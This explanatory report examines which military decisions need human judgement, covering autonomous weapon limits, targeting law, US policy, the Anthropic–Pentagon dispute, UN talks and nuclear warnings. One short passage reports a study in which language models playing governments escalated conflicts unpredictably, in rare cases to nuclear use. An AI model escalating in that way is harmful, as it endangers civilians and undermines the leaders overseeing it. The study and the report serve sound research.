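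A drone that searches 100 km² for four hours, with two civilian lorries per square kilometre, 30 more entering each hour and a 1% error rate, will make 3.2 mistakes on average. If commanders limit it to 10 km² and half an hour, and ten lorries an hour enter the smaller area, the average falls to 0.25 with the same recognition software. The drone will also find fewer real targets, so such limits work best when intelligence already shows roughly where the enemy is.

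Each limit can fail in a different way:

| Limit | What it might have prevented | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Shots at airliners on departure routes | The sensor may place the target in the wrong area |
| Target class | The Tornado shootdown, if the battery had switched off a missile class Iraq didn't have | The machine may give a forbidden target a permitted label |
| Time | The F/A-18 shootdown, if automatic firing had been on only after a confirmed launch | The warning may arrive late or not at all |

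A no-fire zone over Tehran's departure routes might not have saved Flight 752, because the misaligned radar would have placed the airliner outside the zone. The same sensor error can mislead the operator and make the no-fire zone ineffective, so someone has to check the sensor separately.

If satellites had warned of each of the nine ballistic missile attacks and Patriot crews had switched on automatic firing for only ten minutes each time, it would have been on for 90 minutes, compared with more than 30,000 minutes for three weeks of continuous use. But a missile fired from 300 km away lands in about four minutes, so the warning would have to reach every battery almost at once, and the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the equipment to receive it that quickly.

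Training affects how well crews use the time they have. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms. Crews who train with software that is always right learn to agree with it. Instructors could add false tracks, wrong labels and missing codes, and measure how many each crew catches. Crews would also need practice with correct recommendations, or they might learn to reject too many.

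Even a ship with long experience of automated air defence can lose these skills. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was preparing to land on a nearby aircraft carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

ARI also proposes that the military test AI systems before buying them and require each one to come with a document listing its known failures, the gaps in its training data and the uses for which it isn't certified. Commanders could use it to set sensible limits. But a crew under attack won't have time to read it, so the most important warnings need to appear on the screen.

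Some evidence suggests that people make better decisions when the screen shows how confident the software is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 pilots in a simulator with software that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Some knew only how reliable the software was overall, while others could see its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and was more likely to reverse a response when confidence was low. The benefit depends on the confidence figure being accurate, and it may be wrong for an unfamiliar object.

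A short reason may be more useful than a percentage. "No reply" means something different if the battery hasn't loaded all the codes, so the screen could then show "codes missing" instead. It could also show "climbing" beside an aircraft the crew believes is attacking, or "seen by one radar only" beside a supposed missile. An operator can read each of these in a second or two and has a specific reason to hold fire or call another unit.

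## Which decisions are argued to need human judgement

A specific reason to hold fire helps only if an operator decides whether to fire. Governments, lawyers and companies disagree about which decisions a person must make. Most of them start from the law of targeting, which diplomats wrote for human commanders.

### The rules an attacker has to follow

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel haven't ratified it, but both accept its basic rules as customary law.

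The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a bus qualifies by its use while it carries soldiers to the front. The bus becomes a civilian object again when it goes back to carrying civilians.

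Software can handle military equipment, such as tanks, better than vehicles that civilians also use, such as buses. The ICRC points out that a weapon that targets the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks borrowed by soldiers may well attack the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if they discover a mistake. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, so a crew with 12 seconds has to check less than a planner with a week. But the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a commander from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower weapon would have left time to warn civilians or cancel the strike, the commander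 may have to use it. On this view, an air force can't use a lack of time as an excuse if the time was short only because it chose a very fast system.

### Why proportionality is the hardest rule to automate

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law contains no formula, but a programmer would need something like this, with a strike forbidden when

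H > k × A

Here H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated military advantage, and k is the acceptable harm per unit of advantage.

Software can estimate the expected civilian harm from the size of the bomb, the construction of the building and the number of people who usually live there, and it may well do this more consistently than a tired officer. The expected military advantage is much harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the war. Destroying a bridge at nine o'clock might stop an armoured column, while destroying it at ten, after the column has crossed, might achieve nothing, even though the bridge looks the same in images taken at both times.

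There is no agreed value for k, the relative weight of military advantage and civilian injuries. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to weigh the two in the same way. Engineers could train a network on commanders' past decisions, but it would copy their values for k, including those of commanders who accepted too many deaths.

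Even with an accurate estimate of H, a commander still has to use judgement. A strike that is certain to kill three civilians has the same expected toll as one with a 10% chance of killing 30, but a commander could reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

Armed forces do use numerical limits. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The limit determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. Killing five civilians to destroy an empty lorry would be well under the limit and still excessive. A weapon programmed to fire whenever expected civilian deaths were below the limit would carry out that strike.

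Autonomous weapons make the judgement harder because the commander has to make it before knowing what the weapon will hit. The ICRC considers that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander has to be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful. Suppose a drone will attack whichever of ten radars switches on first. Nine are in empty fields, and the tenth is beside a block of flats where a strike would probably kill 40 people. If all ten are equally likely to switch on first, the average is four deaths. The strike beside the flats could be illegal even if that average seems acceptable. The commander would have to exclude that radar from the search or attack it with a weapon that somebody can call off.

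The commander may sometimes count the benefit of several strikes together. The ICRC gives the example of autonomous weapons that attack radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. Each strike can then be justified partly by the value of the whole assault. Unrelated strikes during the same flight have to be justified separately, and a drone's camera images don't show whether its next target belongs to the plan.

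A sensible approach is to have software estimate the harm and a person decide whether the military advantage justifies it. If there is time, the person can also ask how the software reached its estimate.

### Seven decisions compared

| Decision | Case for a person | Case for delegation | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a defence to automatic | Someone has to consider what else is in the area | The attack may come before anyone acts | Ship's captain or battery commander, within orders from above |
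| Shooting at an inbound munition | The label may be wrong, and debris may fall on people | Often no time, and nobody aboard | The crew, or the weapon under supervision |
| Shooting at a crewed aircraft | The people aboard may be friends or passengers | An enemy aircraft may fire first | Air-defence crew or pilot, sometimes after permission from higher command |
| Striking a person or building | Legal status depends on conduct and use | Jamming may cut off the operator | Commander with targeting authority, then the crew or drone operator |
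| Accepting expected civilian deaths | There is no agreed scale for comparing them with military advantage | Software can estimate the deaths more consistently | Commander, or a higher authority above a set number |
| Widening a war | It depends on politics and the enemy's intentions | Units under attack can't wait for the capital | Political leaders, though units may defend themselves |
| Answering a nuclear warning | A false alarm could kill millions | An attack may kill the leaders first | The president or an equivalent leader in most nuclear states |

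If an attack begins when the weapon is activated, a captain who sets Aegis to fire automatically is making a legal decision about every launch that follows. Activation is a good point at which to require human judgement, because there is often time to consider shipping lanes, airline routes and the likely threat. The captain may have to decide again if the ship moves closer to an airport.

The decision to fire at an incoming munition is the least disputed one to delegate to a machine. An enemy missile is a military objective by nature. The ICRC says that nearly all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, that many stay in one place, and that most operate where there are no civilians. The remaining objection is that the system may mistake an aircraft for a missile, as happened when Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft in 2003.

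A crewed fighter is a military objective by nature, so a rule that allowed autonomous attacks only on such objectives would still let a weapon kill the pilot. The case for requiring a human decision before attacking crewed aircraft is mainly practical. Aircraft are easy to confuse with one another, and a mistake can kill hundreds of passengers. A large radar will also often detect an aircraft several minutes before it becomes dangerous, so there is less reason to automate the decision than there is against a supersonic missile, which leaves only a few seconds.

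Attacks on people are even harder to delegate, because a person can become protected from attack in seconds. Soldiers mustn't attack someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to aim it. There is also no single agreed sign of surrender, since some countries treat a white flag as a surrender and others only as a request to talk.

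Neither artillery shells nor autonomous drones can recognise surrender, but a gunner fires at a place where someone believes the enemy to be at that moment, and the shell lands within a minute or two. If a drone searches for hours, the belief behind the strike is much older. The difference is small if the drone searches one trench for 30 seconds, so the length of the search should matter at least as much as the label "autonomous".

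Buildings change status more slowly, so attackers usually have time to check them, as the US military had before it struck the school in Minab.

### Law, responsibility and dignity

The legal argument for human judgement is that the law places duties on people, and a machine can't owe a duty or be tried in court. Additional Protocol I, for example, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The best reply is that a commander who sets a weapon's limits and activates it has already made the decision. The ICRC agrees that a person always decides to launch the weapon, so the two sides differ mostly over how long a commander's judgement remains valid after activation. It is easier to accept that the judgement still holds when a weapon operates for thirty seconds over open water than when it operates for a day over a town.

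The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a weapon makes choices that neither its designers nor its commander could predict, it would be unfair to blame any of them for what it does, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. But a state could answer that a commander is to blame for activating a weapon that unpredictable, since commanders are already responsible for using weapons they don't understand.

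Human control doesn't guarantee that anyone faces trial, though. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that the crew hadn't known it was a hospital. Autonomy would make such cases more common by adding programmers, suppliers and testers who each know only part of what happened. Detailed logs would help establish what happened, whether or not a person fires the weapon.

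The dignity argument applies however accurate the weapon is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine has no morality and can't die, so it shouldn't have the power to decide whether a person lives. On this view, a human should at least recognise the target as a person before killing them.

Sceptics reply that death by a shell fired at a map reference is no more dignified. They have a point, because the gunner may never think about the individual either. But states have long given people more protection than objects. The ICRC cites the 1997 treaty that banned mines triggered by a person but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The dignity argument can justify a similar distinction for drones. It doesn't as easily justify letting a machine kill the crew of a tank, which any rule that protects people but not military vehicles would allow.

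### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't panic, want revenge or need sleep, and it can take more risk before firing because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property.

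This is the strongest argument for delegation, because if it were true, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. But it is still a prediction, since the survey covers only how badly people can behave and doesn't test how a robot would do in the same situation. The robot also has to recognise a civilian before it can hold fire, and most of the advantages Arkin lists for robots don't help with that.

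The average error rate can be misleading too. Suppose soldiers misidentify 3% of targets every day. A network misidentifies 0.5% on 99 days out of 100, and 50% on the other day, when refugees start using a type of vehicle it has learned to attack. Its average is about 1%, a third of the soldiers' rate. But if it guides 1,000 drones that day, it will make about 500 mistakes, compared with 30 for the soldiers. People also make correlated mistakes, such as when they all rely on the same wrong database entry, but they are more likely to notice families on the road.

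An army could test whether people or software judge targets better by giving both the same recordings, including surrenders, disguises and civilian vehicles that neither had seen before, and publishing the worst results as well as the average. If the software did better, the humanitarian case for having a person decide whether to fire would be much weaker, though the legal and dignity arguments would remain.

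### Escalation

Two automatic forces might also draw their governments into a larger war. Paul Scharre compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices fell and largely recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but two hostile navies have no shared authority that can stop both of their systems at once.

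Another worry is that language models may escalate conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play the governments of eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and choosing from a list of moves in a game differs from advising a president, so the study is a reason to test newer models rather than evidence of how they would behave.

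The main reply is that machines can make war less likely to spread because nobody grieves when they are destroyed. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved and then cancelled a retaliatory strike. He said he had learned that the strike might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an aircraft with no crew. If his account is accurate, the lack of a crew helped prevent the strike, but a person still weighed the possible deaths against the loss of a drone and decided not to attack. Software following a rule to retaliate against the battery that shot down the drone would have had no instruction to stop.

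Units under attack need authority to shoot back without first asking national leaders. American rules already give commanders that right, and a limited version could apply to software. For example, software could intercept incoming missiles automatically but leave any decision to attack the launch site to a person, because the launcher might be in another country and attacking it could start another war.

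### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2023), says they must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. American officials say that what is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. They mean judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and people may make all of those decisions before activating it.

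This flexibility makes sense because a sailor who presses "approve" for every missile without looking may exercise less judgement than a captain who carefully sets the conditions and then leaves the gun in automatic. But an outsider can't easily say what would violate the rule, because almost any weapon involves some human judgement at some stage.

The directive requires a weapon that needs senior review to be approved twice, once before development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering give the first approval, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon finishes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or requests further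 instructions. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though they still need testing and legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturating attacks, provided they don't select people as targets.
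- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships on operations, again only against objects. The Pentagon added this exemption in 2023.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

The exemption for crewed sites makes sense where physics limits the time to respond. But it depends on the weapon's purpose and ignores how crowded the sky is, so it treats a gun on an empty ocean the same as one near an airport. The newer exemption is harder to justify, because losing an uncrewed boat means losing only money and perhaps the mission.

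In 2026, ARI still treated the directive's rule on human judgement as current policy. That January, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products, and this change to contracts caused more trouble than any other that year.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted two exceptions to that clause, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

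Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the military had no interest in illegal surveillance and didn't want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and wouldn't let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides described nearly the same limit on weapons, but disagreed about whether a supplier could write it into a contract. The Pentagon can change a limit that exists only as policy.

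The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. In court the government argued that a supplier that set its own limits on use might disable or alter its software during an operation. Anthropic's executives replied in sworn statements that the company had never asked for a role in approving military operations and couldn't access the government's secure systems to switch Claude off.

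The first rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Both courts were ruling on the government's treatment of a supplier, not on whether Claude could choose targets reliably.

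The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon reportedly covered a hypothetical missile attack, but the two sides dispute what Amodei said, and no public recording confirms either account. According to the Washington Post, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official told the Post that Amodei had answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

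The missile-defence example is a poor test of the dispute, whoever is right. Interceptors rely on radar tracks and specialised fire-control software, and a language model would add little to them in the seconds available. An exception for missile defence would also be easy to write, because the target is a warhead and not a person. The Pentagon's broader point, that a commander can't telephone a supplier in the middle of an attack, is more convincing. But it is a reason to make restrictions precise beforehand, not to drop them, and a supplier that thinks its product will fail at a task has a good reason not to sell it for that task.

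### Where other governments draw the line

| | New binding treaty | Role it wants people to have |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross (ICRC) | Yes, urgently | Supervise weapons that may attack only objects that are military by nature |
| Britain | Has argued that existing law is enough | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| China | Yes in principle, for a narrow class of weapons | Keep the ability to stop the weapon |
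| Russia | No | Control in a form that each state chooses |
| Israel | No | Judgement spread over design, testing and use |

Britain's 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate" human involvement. Much of the policy's effect depends on who decides what is appropriate, as with the American wording.

In a 2022 paper, China proposed a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. It would ban only "unacceptable" ones, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon needed all five features to be banned, a drone that could find and attack people by itself would still be "acceptable" as long as someone could switch it off. Such a ban would affect very little, because few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop.

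Russia has accepted that people should control autonomous weapons, and has mentioned limits on their targets, area and time of use as ways to do this. But it objects to international rules about which limits to apply. Israel has argued that more precise autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm and that existing law already covers them. Both arguments would be more persuasive if the two countries published how they apply those limits and the error rates of their weapons.

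### The UN talks in 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to write the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Varella (2026), reporting for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, describes a session in March at which delegates worked through a draft the chair had circulated in December. The draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines these weapons much as the ICRC does.

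The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of the chair's presentation. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text wasn't yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. The draft from July gives a good idea of its contents, though delegates may have changed the wording in the final session. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists its main elements:

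- A ban on using these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.
- A requirement for human judgement and control, with practical measures for achieving it.
- Testing in realistic and varied conditions.
- Target identification, selection and engagement that are adequately predictable and reliable.

The draft didn't ban weapons that target people, and it dropped a rule from earlier versions that limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. These two limits would have changed the most. The ICRC asked for both to be included, but still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also welcomed the draft's mix of bans and regulations as a valuable framework.

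Without those limits, most of the draft restates what careful armed forces say they already do. Having them agree to it in writing would still be useful, because outsiders could then ask how they meet the requirement for realistic testing. But a state could comply with the draft and still send out a drone that recognises soldiers by their shape.

Governments then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The organisers also had to cancel some formal meetings because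 Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

Countries at the UN talks gave the experts two more years to produce an agreement. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying the path to a binding treaty is "still open". The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

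The mandate is the first to ask for an agreement, but any of the 128 members can still block it in 2028. Supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 after consensus talks had produced only restrictions. That treaty greatly reduced mine casualties, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have less effect without those three, because they are among the countries developing the most advanced ones.

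### Answering a nuclear warning

The major powers come closest to agreeing on the need for human judgement when the decision concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain has made a similar commitment about its own weapons. The American policy of 2022 goes further and requires a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

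The statement by Biden and Xi is a political commitment with no way to check compliance. It also does not cover software that detects launches, assesses whether they are real or recommends a response. A president with a few minutes and a screen showing "attack confirmed" controls the decision, but the software's assessment may already have determined what the president decides.

The best-known false alarm shows why assessing a warning matters as much as giving the final order. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't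 trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war. His reasoning is still a good example of what a person can add. He recognised that five missiles would be a strange attack by comparing the alarm with what he knew about American strategy, which wasn't in the satellite data. A program could have done this only if somebody had thought of a rule for it beforehand.

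Bayes' rule shows why he was right to be suspicious. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and that satellites detect 99% of attacks but raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%. If a radar with the same error rates then confirms it, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the chance rises to about 91%. Waiting for the second sensor is worth far more than deciding quickly on the first, but the remaining 9% chance of a false alarm is still far too high to justify starting a nuclear war.

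The argument for automation is that an attack might kill the leaders before they could respond, and that an enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike first. In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed for this reason that the United States consider an automated response system. The Soviet Union had built a similar system, Perimeter, which by most accounts wasn't fully automatic. If leaders had activated it in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the military command, it would have passed authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would still have had to launch the missiles themselves.

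So even the Soviet designers apparently left the last step to people. A government can also deal with the same fear in safer ways. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and once satellites and radars have confirmed the launch, a president may have ten minutes or less to launch land-based missiles before the warheads destroy them in their silos. That deadline applies only to the missiles in silos. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later, so a government that is willing to lose its land-based missiles can wait until it knows whether the warheads were real. It would also need a chain of successors with secure communications, in case the president didn't survive.
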